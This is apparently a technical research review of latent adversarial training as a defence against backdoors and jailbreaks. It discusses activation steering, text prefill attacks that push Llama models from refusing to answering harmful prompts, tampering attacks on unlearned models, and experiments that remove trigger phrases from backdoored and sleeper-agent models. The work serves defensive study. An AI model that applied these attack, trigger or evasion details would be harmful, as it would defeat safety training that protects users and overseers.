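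Other searches also failed. GEPA, an automatic prompt optimizer, mostly produced instructions to repeat the steered answer, and in the published example the model refused them. When the researchers put the steered answer in the prompt and told the 1B Llama model to copy it, the model did so word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones. The same words can therefore come from different internal states, so even if a proof shows that no prompt reproduces a steered state, some prompt may still produce the same answer.

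Mishra and colleagues also tried prefix tuning, which puts up to 15 freely chosen vectors, instead of tokens, in front of the prompt. These vectors didn't reproduce the steered answers either. The theorems don't cover this case, and the failure could be due to the optimizer. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, optimized one to five such vectors to make a model generate a given passage exactly. This worked reliably for passages up to a length proportional to the number of vectors. Their task was easier in one respect, because no harmful request came between the vectors and the answer.

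Text can often get past refusal without matching any steered state. Forcing Llama-3-8B-Instruct to begin its answer with "Here" raised the share of 572 harmful prompts it answered from 3.8% to 92.8%, close to the 99% it answered under steering. A model trained with LAT answered none of the prompts under this text attack but 91% under steering. These figures count any response that contained none of a list of common refusal phrases, so some of the responses may not have been useful to an attacker.

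The theorems, like the injectivity result, assume unlimited precision. As a check, the researchers repeated the experiments on a 4-bit version of the Llama model and got similar results.

### What carries over to latent adversarial training

The steering theorems cover adding the same vector at every position. LAT uses an optimizer to find a separate vector for each prompt position, so the theorems don't automatically apply to it.

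The difference-of-means theorem requires v to be a real-analytic function of the weights. LAT's optimizer shortens δ only when δ's norm exceeds ε, and this switch between two rules violates the condition. The counting argument for random vectors applies to LAT only in a weaker form. The LAT objective doesn't favour reachable activations, so an exact match with a prompt's activation would be a coincidence, but this doesn't prove that it never happens.

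The theorem about forced collisions doesn't carry over to LAT. It depends on adding the same vector at the next position, where that vector no longer produces a match. LAT can add a different vector at each position, so it can match another prompt at every position of the original one. The earlier example did this by changing the activations of "How do I build a bomb?" into those of "How do I build a boat?"

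However, even this match no longer holds once the model starts its answer. The LAT recipe of Sheshadri and colleagues perturbs only the prompt positions. Suppose it does so at layer 16. At the first answer token, layers 1 to 16 still use the activations that the bomb prompt produced below the perturbation. The token's activation at layer 16 is therefore the same as if it followed the unperturbed bomb prompt. If the model is injective at that layer, no other text can produce this activation.

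Only the original text can account for all the activations at layer 16, in both the prompt and the answer, and in that case δ must be zero. This follows from injectivity alone, so no single text can match all the activations when δ is nonzero, however the optimizer found it. If LAT perturbs several layers, the same reasoning applies to the earliest one it changes.

In the boat example, the model predicts the first token of its answer exactly as it would for the boat prompt. From then on, the lower layers use activations from the bomb prompt and the upper layers use those from the boat prompt. No text puts the model in this mixed state. Perturbing the embeddings doesn't create this mixture, because there are no layers below them. The perturbed embeddings have a matching prompt if each one is exactly the embedding of some token.

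### Exact matches and near matches

These results establish that perturbed activations almost never match a prompt exactly. But this is true even of the negligible shifts discussed earlier, so the lack of an exact match is weak evidence about whether penalizing such activations is wasteful. Mishra and colleagues leave the distance to the nearest reachable activation to future work.

LAT moves an activation by at most ε, so the perturbed activation is never further than ε from the one the original prompt produces. Whether that counts as near depends on the model and the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of activations among 100,000 prompts was 0.129 apart at the middle layer. Von Strauss proves that no two activations in a set can coincide if each moves by less than half the smallest distance between them. Half the distance here is about 0.06. A bound of 6.0 is roughly 90 times larger,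 so a ball of that size could contain the activations of other prompts. But 0.129 is the smallest distance among about 5 billion pairs, and most prompts' activations will be much further from their neighbors. These distances don't show how a perturbation affects the model's output, which researchers have measured by making perturbations gradually larger.

A counting bound limits how much of such a ball text could cover. As an illustration, we assume a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, activations of 4,096 dimensions, and a ball of radius 10ε, where ε is now the distance we accept as near. These are round numbers, not measurements of any model. For a LAT bound of 6.0, ε would be 0.6. We ask how many prompts are needed for every point in the ball to be within ε of some prompt's activation.

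Each prompt covers at most a ball of radius ε around its own activation. The large ball has 10^4096 times the volume of a small one, so covering it takes at least 10^4096 prompts. There are 32,000^n prompts of length n, which is about 10^(4.505n), so we need

n ≥ 4,096 / 4.505 ≈ 910 tokens

Shorter prompts cover almost nothing. All the prompts of 100 tokens together could cover at most a fraction of about 10^−3645 of the ball.

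Meyer and colleagues use a related count to bound the number from above. A ball of radius r in d dimensions can hold at most (1 + 2r/ε)^d points that are all more than ε apart. For r = 10ε and d = 4096, this is 21^4096, or about 10^5416. If we add points until no more fit, every place in the ball is within ε of one of them. So 10^5416 perfectly placed activations would be enough, which corresponds to prompts of about 1,200 tokens. More would be needed in practice, because nothing makes the activations of real prompts spread so evenly, and many of them fall outside the ball.

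These figures are for a single position, but LAT changes every position in the prompt. Each further position adds 4,096 dimensions, which take about 13,600 bits to cover to the same accuracy, while each further token provides only about 15 bits. Coming close to every possible perturbation of a seven-token prompt would require allowing texts of at least 6,365 tokens, including a long passage added before the seven positions. A text of only seven tokens provides about 1/900 of the bits needed.

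But the bound covers every point in the ball, and real activations fill far less than the whole space. Meyer and colleagues replaced the ball with an ellipsoid that enclosed the vectors from 10,000 random prompts and could be narrow in some directions. For Llama-3.2-1B, this reduced the exponent in their count by about 17%. Reducing an exponent of 4,096 by 17% would divide the count by about 10^700. The ellipsoid is only an outer limit, so the vectors may fill much less space.

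If real activations varied along only 100 directions, covering a ball of radius 10ε within those directions would take at least 10^100 prompts, and there are at least that many 23-token prompts. Counting would then no longer rule out a close match for perturbations along those directions, although it wouldn't show that one exists. But a perturbation of length 6.0 at right angles to all 100 directions would leave the activation at least 6.0 away from any that text produces, however many prompts there are.

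## How models behave on perturbed activations, and what that predicts about real inputs

Several measures estimate how far a perturbed activation is from the activations that text produces, and all of them misclassify some states. Researchers have also perturbed the activations of trained models, without retraining them, and recorded how the models' behaviour changes.

### Measuring distance from real activations

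The plain L2 norm treats every direction alike, and it needs a reference distance because any new prompt's activation lies at some distance from every activation on record. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) provide such a reference for the Earth Mover's Distance, the least total movement that turns one set of points into another. They compare the altered activations with the natural ones, then compare the natural ones with themselves to get the reference. But this measure applies to whole sets and does not assess individual activations.

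The Mahalanobis distance takes the spread of real activations into account:

D(h)² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the real activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.5 along another. A shift of 6 from the mean is then 0.6 standard deviations along the wide axis but 12 along the narrow one.

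*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses this distance to test whether an activation is in-distribution. The method reduces activations to their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and sets the limit at the 95th percentile of the observed distances, so about 5% of the activations used to set the limit fall outside it. The method cannot detect changes outside the retained components.

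The formula effectively fits an ellipsoid to the data, so it fails when the data are curved. Suppose the activations for the seven days of the week lie evenly on a circle of radius 1. Each is at a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.4 from the mean, while the empty centre of the circle is at distance 0, so the formula scores a point with no real activations nearby as the most typical. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives evidence that curvature matters in practice. On questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", moving activations along a fitted curved surface produced outputs that resembled the model's natural ones, while moving them in a straight line produced outputs much further from natural behaviour.

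Another approach is to rebuild the activation from familiar parts and measure what is left over. One version uses principal components, the main directions in which activations vary, and detects perturbations at right angles to all of them. Another uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rebuilds each activation from a few features in a large learned dictionary. Neither version detects a state that combines familiar parts in a way that no text produces, such as the Alignment Research Center's example in which two copies of the same value disagree.

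SAEs also make errors on real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports Gurnee's finding that replacing an early activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector equally far from the original. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) later found that these errors were not unusual when compared with more realistic baselines. A large reconstruction error may therefore reflect a flaw in the autoencoder.

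In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) avoid assuming any particular shape by training a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into plausible activations. They trained it on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing real activations with SAE reconstructions raised the language-modelling loss by 0.198. Replacing them with activations that were half noised and then restored by the diffusion model raised it by only 0.051.

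The generated activations still don't match real ones exactly. Luo and colleagues compared the two using the Fréchet distance, which depends only on means and covariances. For the 8B model, the distance between two samples of real activations was 2.60. Generated activations scored 5.93 and SAE reconstructions 6.91, so the generated score was closer to the SAE score than to the real one. The results were much better for a 1B model, where the same three distances were 0.22, 0.53 and 1.99. The diffusion model also treats each token position separately. If we took half the positions from one prompt and half from another, every activation would look ordinary even though no text produces the whole set.

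Luo and colleagues then used the diffusion model to correct steered activations by adding noise to each and having the model remove it. They tested 500 random SAE directions on the 8B model. At the same strength of the intended concept, the corrected activations produced more fluent text, which suggests that some of the damage from steering comes from leaving the region of real activations rather than from the concept itself. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes this kind of damage in its model of steering, so it isn't further evidence.

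### Plateaus around real activations

Small perturbations often have little effect on a model's output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) takes the activations of two prompts after the first layer, moves in a straight line from one to the other, and records the model's output. The output barely changes within certain regions and changes sharply at their boundaries. These regions are absent in models with random weights and appear during training, and their boundaries are sharper in larger models and after more training. Prompts with different meanings tend to lie in different regions, and a path between two prompts typically crosses only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of the network's units switch on or off along it.

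Most points on a path between the activations of real prompts have no matching prompt, as the proofs for steered activations suggest, but the model treats them almost exactly like a nearby real prompt. If LAT finds a failure in the same region as the original prompt, that prompt probably fails too, and penalizing the perturbed state adds little. The perturbations that matter for hidden triggers have to cross into another region. Interpolation between real prompts can't show how the model behaves in regions that contain no prompt, and an optimizer can reach those regions.

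Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far these plateaus extend in different directions. They rotated an activation at layer 2 toward a chosen direction and measured the resulting change at the second-to-last layer. The rotation kept the activation's length constant, which separates the effect of direction from that of size. A 60-degree rotation moves the activation by a distance equal to its length. The plateau ends at the angle where the change at the later layer passes a threshold. For each direction, they took the median change over 30 short web texts.

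Some of their directions came from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They compared these with mixtures of two such directions, and fitted the edge of the plateau with the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

where x and y are the amounts of the two directions, each scaled so that 1 is enough to leave the plateau alone. If p = 2, the model responds only to the overall size of the scaled perturbation. If p is above 2, a mixture has to be larger than a pure direction to have the same effect. The fit gave p ≈ 2.3 for the concept directions across six models, and about 2 for random directions and principal components.

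The effect is consistent but small. An even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure direction, which is only about 5% larger at p = 2.3. Individual directions differed far more. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the response by the change in the model's predictions, the most and least responsive directions differed by a factor of up to about 70. An L2 bound of the same size in every direction therefore allows perturbations with very unequal effects. The result for principal components is also relevant to LAT, because it means the model need not be especially sensitive to a direction along which real activations vary a lot.

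### Sensitive directions

Differences between real activations are a natural guess for directions that matter to a model's output. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) computed the gradient of the output along these differences and along random directions. From layer 3 on, the gradients were significantly larger along the real differences, even when the random directions had the same covariance as real activations. But a gradient describes only infinitesimal steps, and a perturbation of length 6.0 may cross a boundary that the gradient doesn't reflect.

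Larger steps need a careful baseline. Moving a fraction t of the way from activation x toward another activation y gives

x + t(y − x) = (1 − t)x + ty

so this adds some of y and also removes some of x. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* points out that it is unfair to compare this with directions that leave x alone. Its fairer test adds the difference between two other activations. For both real activations and random ones with matching covariance, moving toward another activation changed the output more than adding an unrelated difference did. Some of the apparent sensitivity to real directions therefore came from erasing the original activation.

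*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* summarizes a similar asymmetry found by Lindsey. Removing an SAE feature from an activation harmed performance significantly more than doubling the feature did. Both changes move the activation the same distance in opposite directions, so L2 distance doesn't distinguish them.

A model may also undo part of a perturbation in later layers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected vectors into the residual stream and compared the resulting stream with that of an undisturbed run. Over the following layers, the angle between the two streams shrank toward zero, and the component of their difference along the injected vector decayed exponentially. The paper describes this as active recovery, but the decay shows only that the original vector fades, not that its effects do. Later layers add new content to both streams, which can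 reduce the angle between them even if the difference remains, and a layer that uses the injected information may rewrite it in another direction.

### How few numbers control the output

An optimizer that looks for sensitive directions can find very effective ones. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, altered activations just after the embedding table and optimized the change until the model produced a chosen continuation exactly. Both the starting text and the continuation were strings of random tokens, so the model had no tendency to produce the continuation by itself. For each setting, Fort estimated t_max, the length of continuation at which half of the attempts succeed. It followed a simple rule:

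t_max = κ · f · a / n

Here a is the number of altered positions, f is the fraction of activation values the optimizer may change at each position, and n is the number of texts on which the same perturbation must work. The constant κ depends on the model. It was about 24 for the Pythia model with 70 million parameters and about 128 for the one with 1.4 billion.

In the larger of these, an activation has 2,048 numbers, so controlling each output token took about 16 of them. At that rate, altering 256 numbers at one position would be enough to dictate about 16 tokens. The five Pythia models needed about 15 to 24 numbers per token, and Microsoft's Phi-1 needed 48. In the smallest Pythia model, the perturbation kept its full strength across 100 tokens of intervening text. With 2,000 tokens in between, one position still controlled about eight output tokens.

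Fort also attacked the smallest model by replacing input tokens. It took about eight input tokens to dictate one output token, while changing the activations at one position dictated 24. A token carries about 16 bits, while the activations at one position are 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Per bit of output, the attacks therefore needed about eight bits of text or about 22 bits of activation, although the model may not use all 16 bits of each number. Fort sees this rough similarity as evidence that activation attacks are strong because they control more dimensions.

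Fort's procedure, as described, doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so these results quantify the earlier concern that an unbounded search can write a harmful answer into the activations. LAT's bound ε and its 8 or 16 search steps leave far less room for this but don't rule it out. A single perturbation that has to work on many different prompts is better evidence, because it has less capacity to determine each answer separately.

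### Harmless and misleading divergence

The same doubt affects interpretability research, where researchers routinely replace part of an activation and take the resulting behaviour as evidence of how the model normally works. Grant and colleagues call the altered states divergent when they leave the natural distribution. They prove that replacing coordinates will eventually produce divergent states unless the region of natural activations is a box aligned with the axes. For example, suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, and two of them are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from the first point and the second from the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. The researchers also found divergence in language models with three common methods: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with SAE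 reconstructions, and swapping a learned part of one activation into another.

They class a divergence as harmless if later computation ignores it. For example, if a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 leaves the result unchanged, even if v moves h extremely far from real activations. They call a divergence pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs. The model may then behave as the researcher predicted, but for the wrong reason. The altered state may also contain a dormant change, which affects the model only in contexts the researcher didn't test. Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

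In LAT, if the output doesn't change along some direction, the gradient there is zero and the search doesn't move that way. The optimizer therefore tends to avoid harmless divergence and use its budget on changes that affect behaviour. These changes may act through the pathway of a real trigger or through a hidden one, and training against a hidden pathway could leave the real trigger intact.

There is no reliable way yet to tell harmless divergence from pernicious divergence. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason, so a proposed test has no correct answers to check against. The size of the divergence doesn't distinguish them either, since both kinds can be large.

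### Tampering as a predictor of failures on text

A developer might still learn something from unrealistic states if models that fail in them also tend to fail on unforeseen inputs. Casper (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, compares such tests to loading a building with several times the weight it will carry. A building that passes is probably safe under ordinary loads. The analogy works only if the extreme test strains the same parts as ordinary use, and that needs evidence for language models.

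Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested the idea on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case hazardous biology. They used eight unlearning methods and mostly took eight checkpoints from each. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks on the input text and six kinds of tampering. Two of the tampering attacks perturbed activations, one deleted some weights, and three fine-tuned the model briefly. They measured an attack's success by how much it raised the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test.

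Che and colleagues required each attack to use the same change for all questions, to avoid the problem raised by Fort's results, where a perturbation simply forces the desired answer. A higher score should then mean that the model still has the knowledge.

Success under tampering (activation perturbations, weight deletion and fine-tuning on harmless text) correlated positively with success under the text attacks. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation across all 11 attacks. Correlations involving tampering were generally weaker and more varied than those between text attacks, which ranged from 0.78 to 0.97.

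The more useful test is whether tampering improves predictions for a developer who has already run some text attacks. Che and colleagues predicted the success of the worst text attack on each model from the results of other attacks, holding out all models from one unlearning method at a time. With four attacks as predictors, including tampering among the candidates raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83, which increased the variation explained from about 59% to 69%. Tampering didn't consistently help predict the average success of text attacks.

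The five best sets of three predictors all included at least one kind of tampering. Four included some form of fine-tuning and two included perturbations of the embeddings, but none included perturbations of hidden layers, the kind LAT trains against. The evidence for tampering attacks in general as predictors is therefore stronger than the evidence for hidden-layer perturbations in particular.

Fine-tuning also gave a cautious estimate of the worst case. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best text attack in 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a further text attack, which the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team, in 60 models. The correlations were also weaker for this further attack, and only weight deletion and fine-tuning on harmless text remained clear predictors.

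The results have other limits:

- All the models derive from one original, and checkpoints from the same training run are not independent. Che and colleagues therefore don't treat their p-values as formal tests.
- Tampering success on the biology test predicted little about a different biology evaluation from the Institute, once they had allowed for the models' ordinary scores.
- In a separate experiment on nine models and their resistance to jailbreaks, they found no clear correlation between tampering and the main text attacks, although tampering did correlate with a proprietary attack that runs over several turns of conversation.

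### From a set of models to a single state

These correlations are across models, and a likely common cause is how thoroughly training removed the knowledge from each one. If much of it remains, both a prompt and a perturbation can bring it out, but they don't necessarily put the model in similar internal states. A successful perturbation is therefore evidence that the model retains some of the knowledge, but it gives little evidence about whether text could produce that activation.

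Suppose that tampering finds 20 bad states in one model, 40 in another and 60 in a third, and that text can come close to one in 20 of the states in each. The models then have one, two and three failures on text. These counts correlate perfectly with the tampering results, even though 95% of the bad states have no counterpart in text. Conversely, if text could come close to every bad state but all three models had 40 of them, there would be no differences between models to correlate.

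One of the unlearned models was trained with representation rerouting, which pushes the activations for hazardous topics away from their original directions. Its score fell from 0.70 to 0.26, about what guessing would give. The best text attack raised the score only to 0.28, but the best tampering attack raised it to 0.66. The difference could mean that a much stronger text attack exists but hasn't been found. It could also mean that no text input can elicit the remaining knowledge, in which case penalizing what tampering exposes would protect only against people who can alter the model.

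A good predictor is also not necessarily a good training target. Most of the 65 models had not been trained against activation perturbations, so the correlations may not hold for models that have been. Che and colleagues tested one unlearning method with and without LAT. The version with LAT scored 0.39 under the best text attack and 0.64 under the best tampering attack, compared with 0.34 and 0.57 without it. One comparison between selected checkpoints can't establish that LAT made the model worse, but the expected improvement didn't appear. In a later talk, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) said his earlier work on LAT had helped but hadn't solved the problem as he had hoped.

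Judging a single perturbed state would require an experiment within one model. Researchers would collect the perturbations that cause failures, search for text that produces the same internal change, and count how often that text causes the same failure. They would also have to check that the text causes the failure through the same pathway, so they would again face the problem of distinguishing a real mechanism from a hidden one.

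## Perturbation size, layer choice and the removal of hidden triggers

A developer who trains against perturbed activations has to choose a layer and a bound ε on the perturbation's size. If ε is too small, the search never produces the internal change that a hidden trigger makes. If it is too large, the penalty also covers activations that harmless requests produce. Only some layers have a range of ε values that avoids both problems.

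### Finding room for ε

Suppose a backdoored model refuses a harmful prompt unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. At the layer we perturb, the phrase moves the activation in some direction, and the model stops refusing once the activation has moved a distance of 4 in that direction, a point we can call the switch. The activation for the nearest harmless request is a distance of 6 away in another direction.

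If training perturbs only harmful prompts, any ε between 4 and 6 works, because the ball around the harmful prompt's activation then contains the switch but not the harmless request. The LAT recipe of Sheshadri and colleagues perturbs only harmful prompts.

If training also perturbs the harmless request and requires the model to help throughout its ball, the two balls touch at ε = 3, because their centres are 6 apart. At the midpoint, the model would then have to both refuse and help. Reaching the switch takes ε = 4, so no ε reaches it without a conflict. A classifier trained with perturbations on examples of every class has the same limitation.

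At a different layer, the switch might be 8 away and the harmless request still 6. Any ε that reaches the switch then covers the harmless request as well, so neither scheme works. If s is the distance to the switch and d the distance to the nearest harmless request, the conditions are

s < ε < d (perturbing harmful prompts only)

s < ε < d/2 (perturbing both)

Smaller values within the workable range are safer because they leave the model more distance over which to change from refusing to helping. The best value is therefore just above 4, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger won't know this number. The best value also varies between prompts. If one prompt has its switch at 4 and its harmless neighbour at 6, and another has them at 7 and 10, no single ε works for both.

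Even if the perturbation reaches the switch, training may not remove it. With ε = 5, the model can satisfy the objective by moving the switch from 4 to just beyond 5. A secret phrase that moves the activation by 20 would still flip it. Training removes the backdoor only if the change in the weights carries over to these larger shifts, as it did in the earlier linear model.

The conflict with harmless requests also depends on the search's objective. An untargeted search that starts from the bomb prompt succeeds if it reaches the activations of "How do I build a boat?", because a refusal is improbable there. A targeted search doesn't succeed there, because bomb-making instructions are improbable too. A targeted search may therefore avoid reaching the activations of harmless requests even when they lie inside the ball.

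Triggered states may lie close to harmless ones. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) compared hidden states in backdoored models and found that a trigger moves harmful prompts toward harmless ones, well away from the same prompts without the trigger. If this is typical, the trigger shifts a harmful prompt in roughly the direction of the nearest harmless request. Training the model to refuse triggered prompts could then easily affect how it responds to harmless ones. The paper also found that words other than the planted trigger set off the bad behaviour, wherever they stood in the prompt. This makes LAT's task easier, because the search doesn't have to reproduce the effect of one exact phrase.

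### The same ε at different layers

The numbers in the example can't be compared across layers. Activations usually get longer with depth, because every layer adds to the residual stream. A perturbation of length 6 is 60% as long as an activation of length 10, but 6% as long as one of length 100.

Later layers can also amplify a perturbation. If each layer of a 32-layer model stretches a change along some direction by 10%, a perturbation at layer 4 passes through 28 more layers and grows about 14-fold, while one at layer 28 grows by less than half. Other changes shrink, as they do on the plateaus around real activations. So even a bound proportional to the activation's length doesn't equalize the effects.

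The bound may also apply to each token or to the whole prompt. With a per-token bound of 6, the changes to a 100-token prompt can have a combined length of 60. With a whole-prompt bound of 6, the optimizer can change one token by 6 or every token by 0.6. If the optimizer perturbs four layers with a bound of 6 at each, the perturbations can add up, because the residual stream carries earlier changes forward. Four perturbations in the same direction could move the activations at the last of these layers by 24, even if the layers in between don't amplify them.

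At late layers, a perturbation can write the output directly, as in Jermyn's example of the word "kill". Leaving aside a final normalization, the model scores each possible next token by multiplying the last activation with an output vector for that token. Let w_r be the output vector for the first token of the harmful answer and w_c the one for the first token of the refusal, and let the refusal lead by m. The shortest perturbation that reverses their order has length

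m / ‖w_r − w_c‖

If the refusal leads by 8 and the two output vectors are 2 apart, a perturbation of length 4 cancels the lead. The same perturbation overturns the refusal on every prompt where it leads by less than 8, whether or not the model has a backdoor. The simplest way to train a model to resist this perturbation is to make its refusals more confident.

Perturbing too early is also a problem, because before the model has detected the trigger there is no detection signal to turn on, and the optimizer has to imitate the trigger itself. The most useful layers should lie between the point where the model detects the trigger and the point where it has computed its answer. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't locate these layers directly.

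### Guarded switches

Some triggers may have no suitable layer, as a reader objected in a comment on Jermyn's post *Latent Adversarial Training*. In the reader's version of the RSA-2048 example, one activation is very large if the model has seen the factors and very small otherwise. A Surgeon that can make only small changes to any single activation can't flip it. The Surgeon would have to make small changes to the many activations that feed into it, and finding the right changes might be as hard as factoring the number.

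Suppose the recording activation is normally 0 and the model misbehaves when it exceeds 500. A ball with ε = 6 falls far short of that threshold, while a ball with ε = 500 contains almost everything, including the harmless request 6 away. One layer earlier, the model might hold two candidate factors and check whether their product is RSA-2048. A nearly correct pair fails this check just as a random pair does, so the gradient gives the optimizer no direction.

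Restricting the shape of the allowed changes helps more than adjusting their size. If the Surgeon could change any one activation by 500 and no others, it could flip the switch, but it could not reproduce the activations of a harmless request that differs from the harmful prompt in many of them. This supports using the sparsity limit in *Latent Adversarial Training*, as long as the model stores its record in one activation.

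In the discussion, Jermyn also favoured a Surgeon that weighs the size of its edits against the damage they do, instead of one with a fixed limit. The post suggests starting with tight limits and loosening them as the Agent becomes safer. Loosening them gradually would show the edit size at which the model starts to lose useful behaviour, but not whether the search had reached the hidden switch by then.

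Another reader doubted that editing the inner state is easier than searching for adversarial inputs. The RSA-2048 example suggests that this depends on the layer, because editing is much easier at the recording activation but may be no easier before the check. The backdoors in published experiments have no cryptographic protection and respond to particular images, words or sentences.

### Trojans in images, classified text and generated text

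In a 2025 journal paper, Casper and colleagues tested untargeted LAT on three tasks. For each task, they first fine-tuned a model on poisoned data to plant eight backdoors, which they call trojans. They then fine-tuned it on clean data with LAT, ordinary adversarial training, or random perturbations. Ordinary adversarial training perturbs the pixels of an image or the embeddings of a text. The random perturbations had the same length as LAT's and were added to the same hidden layer.

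The random control tests whether the adversarial search matters or whether any noise would work as well. In 4,096 dimensions, only about 1/64 of a random vector's length typically lies along any given direction, so the vector would need a length of about 256 to move an activation by 4 toward the switch. We should therefore expect random noise to miss a specific switch that an optimizer can find.

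For each method, the researchers varied ε and evaluated the model at several points in training. They compared the methods by their Pareto frontiers, the sets of results that no other result beats on both clean-data performance and robustness. LAT in its best layer usually outperformed both alternatives, but its advantage differed greatly between tasks.

The image task used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and the ImageNet dataset. Four triggers were small patches pasted into images, and four were natural features that some images already contained. LAT perturbed the activations after the network's main blocks, just before an averaging step and the final classifier. Every point on the frontiers came from LAT. Its gain in the area under the frontier was 68% greater than that of adversarial training for both the patches and 18 kinds of attack that no method had trained on, but only 1.5%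 greater for the natural features. This last number matters most to a developer worried about triggers that occur in ordinary data.

The choice of layer is surprising, because almost nothing remains between it and the output. In a classifier, though, a late perturbation may still be useful, since the earlier layers can resist it by placing the classes further apart. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) also trains classifiers against changes just before the last layer. It estimates the shift s that a trigger causes there, and minimizes

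loss(clean example) + β · loss(same example, shifted by s)

where the correct class stays the same and β sets how much the second term counts. This penalty covers one estimated shift per example instead of a whole ball, so it includes far fewer states that no trigger produces. Its value then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

For text classification, Casper and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer model, to recognize descriptions of people being injured. The eight trojans were whole sentences with the wrong label, each repeated 250 times in the training data. LAT perturbed layer 3. It increased the area by 1.1% more than adversarial training did for hand-written attacks and by 1.0% more for the trojans. It helped most where a model had to balance clean and robust performance, but the other methods sometimes did better elsewhere on the frontier.

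The third task used Llama-2-7B-chat, perturbed at layer 4 of 32. A keyword such as "alpha" triggered a memorized nonsense sentence, and each of these trojans appeared in 25 training examples. Removal was measured by the model's loss on the trojan text, which should rise as the model forgets it. The experiment was run twice, with the same trojans but clean text from different datasets. With Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, LAT removed the trojans better than adversarial training, but with BeaverTails, adversarial training did better. On BeaverTails, LAT was still better at making the model forget harmful text in general.

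In some runs, training strengthened the trojans. The loss on the trojan text fell below its starting value, which means the model had become more likely to produce the planted sentence. This happened with LAT, adversarial training and random perturbations, in some configurations and at some stopping points, so the effect doesn't require an adversarial search. But all three methods perturb the model, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the perturbations strengthened the trojans or further fine-tuning alone would have done so. Hubinger and colleagues had found in 2024 that adversarial training could strengthen the backdoor in "sleeper agents", models built to misbehave when the prompt says that the year is 2024.

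A developer wouldn't notice such a change, because measuring it requires the trigger. The same problem affects the choice of layer. Casper and colleagues tried different layers and kept those with high clean and robust performance. A developer can measure robustness to known attacks, but not to an unknown trigger. The results therefore show what LAT can achieve with a well-chosen layer, and a developer who has to guess may do worse. Casper and colleagues also describe LAT as less predictable than adversarial training and harder to configure.

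### Five backdoored chat models

Sheshadri and colleagues used targeted LAT for refusal training, unlearning and backdoor removal. For backdoor removal, they used the five models with planted trigger phrases described earlier, which had learned their backdoors through reinforcement learning. They assumed that a developer knows roughly what the bad behaviour is but not what triggers it, so they trained on a separate dataset of harmful and harmless answers rather than on the models' own triggered output.

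The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference. The version with LAT perturbs layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 of 32, and chooses the perturbations by minimizing the same loss with the harmful and harmless answers swapped. Both versions ran for 1,024 steps of 16 examples, mixed with unperturbed training on helpful answers.

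A separate reward model scored the answers for safety, with higher scores for safer answers. The researchers also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. The original models scored 46.4% on it. The table gives the results for four of the triggers.

| Trigger | Reward with trigger, before training | After DPO | After DPO with LAT | MMLU after DPO | MMLU after DPO with LAT |
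|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 46.5% | 45.7% |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 46.5% | 45.8% |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 46.5% | 46.0% |

DPO alone did little to remove the backdoor for some triggers, and it strengthened the backdoor for the fifth, "CalatheaOrnata". This isn't surprising, because the models already behave well without the trigger and ordinary training has little to correct. Adding LAT helped a lot with every trigger, which is the best evidence so far that training on perturbed activations can remove a failure that appears only in response to a particular text.

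DPO with LAT did not fully remove the triggers. Without the trigger, the same four models scored between 3.9 and 4.3 after this training, so the trigger still lowered the reward by 1.1 points for "SpyL4bb" to 3.9 points for "ILoveAppleJuice", compared with about 8 to 15 points before training. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT is a solution to the sleeper-agent problem, but this experiment tested only short trigger phrases, and a sleeper agent also has to recognize something about its situation.

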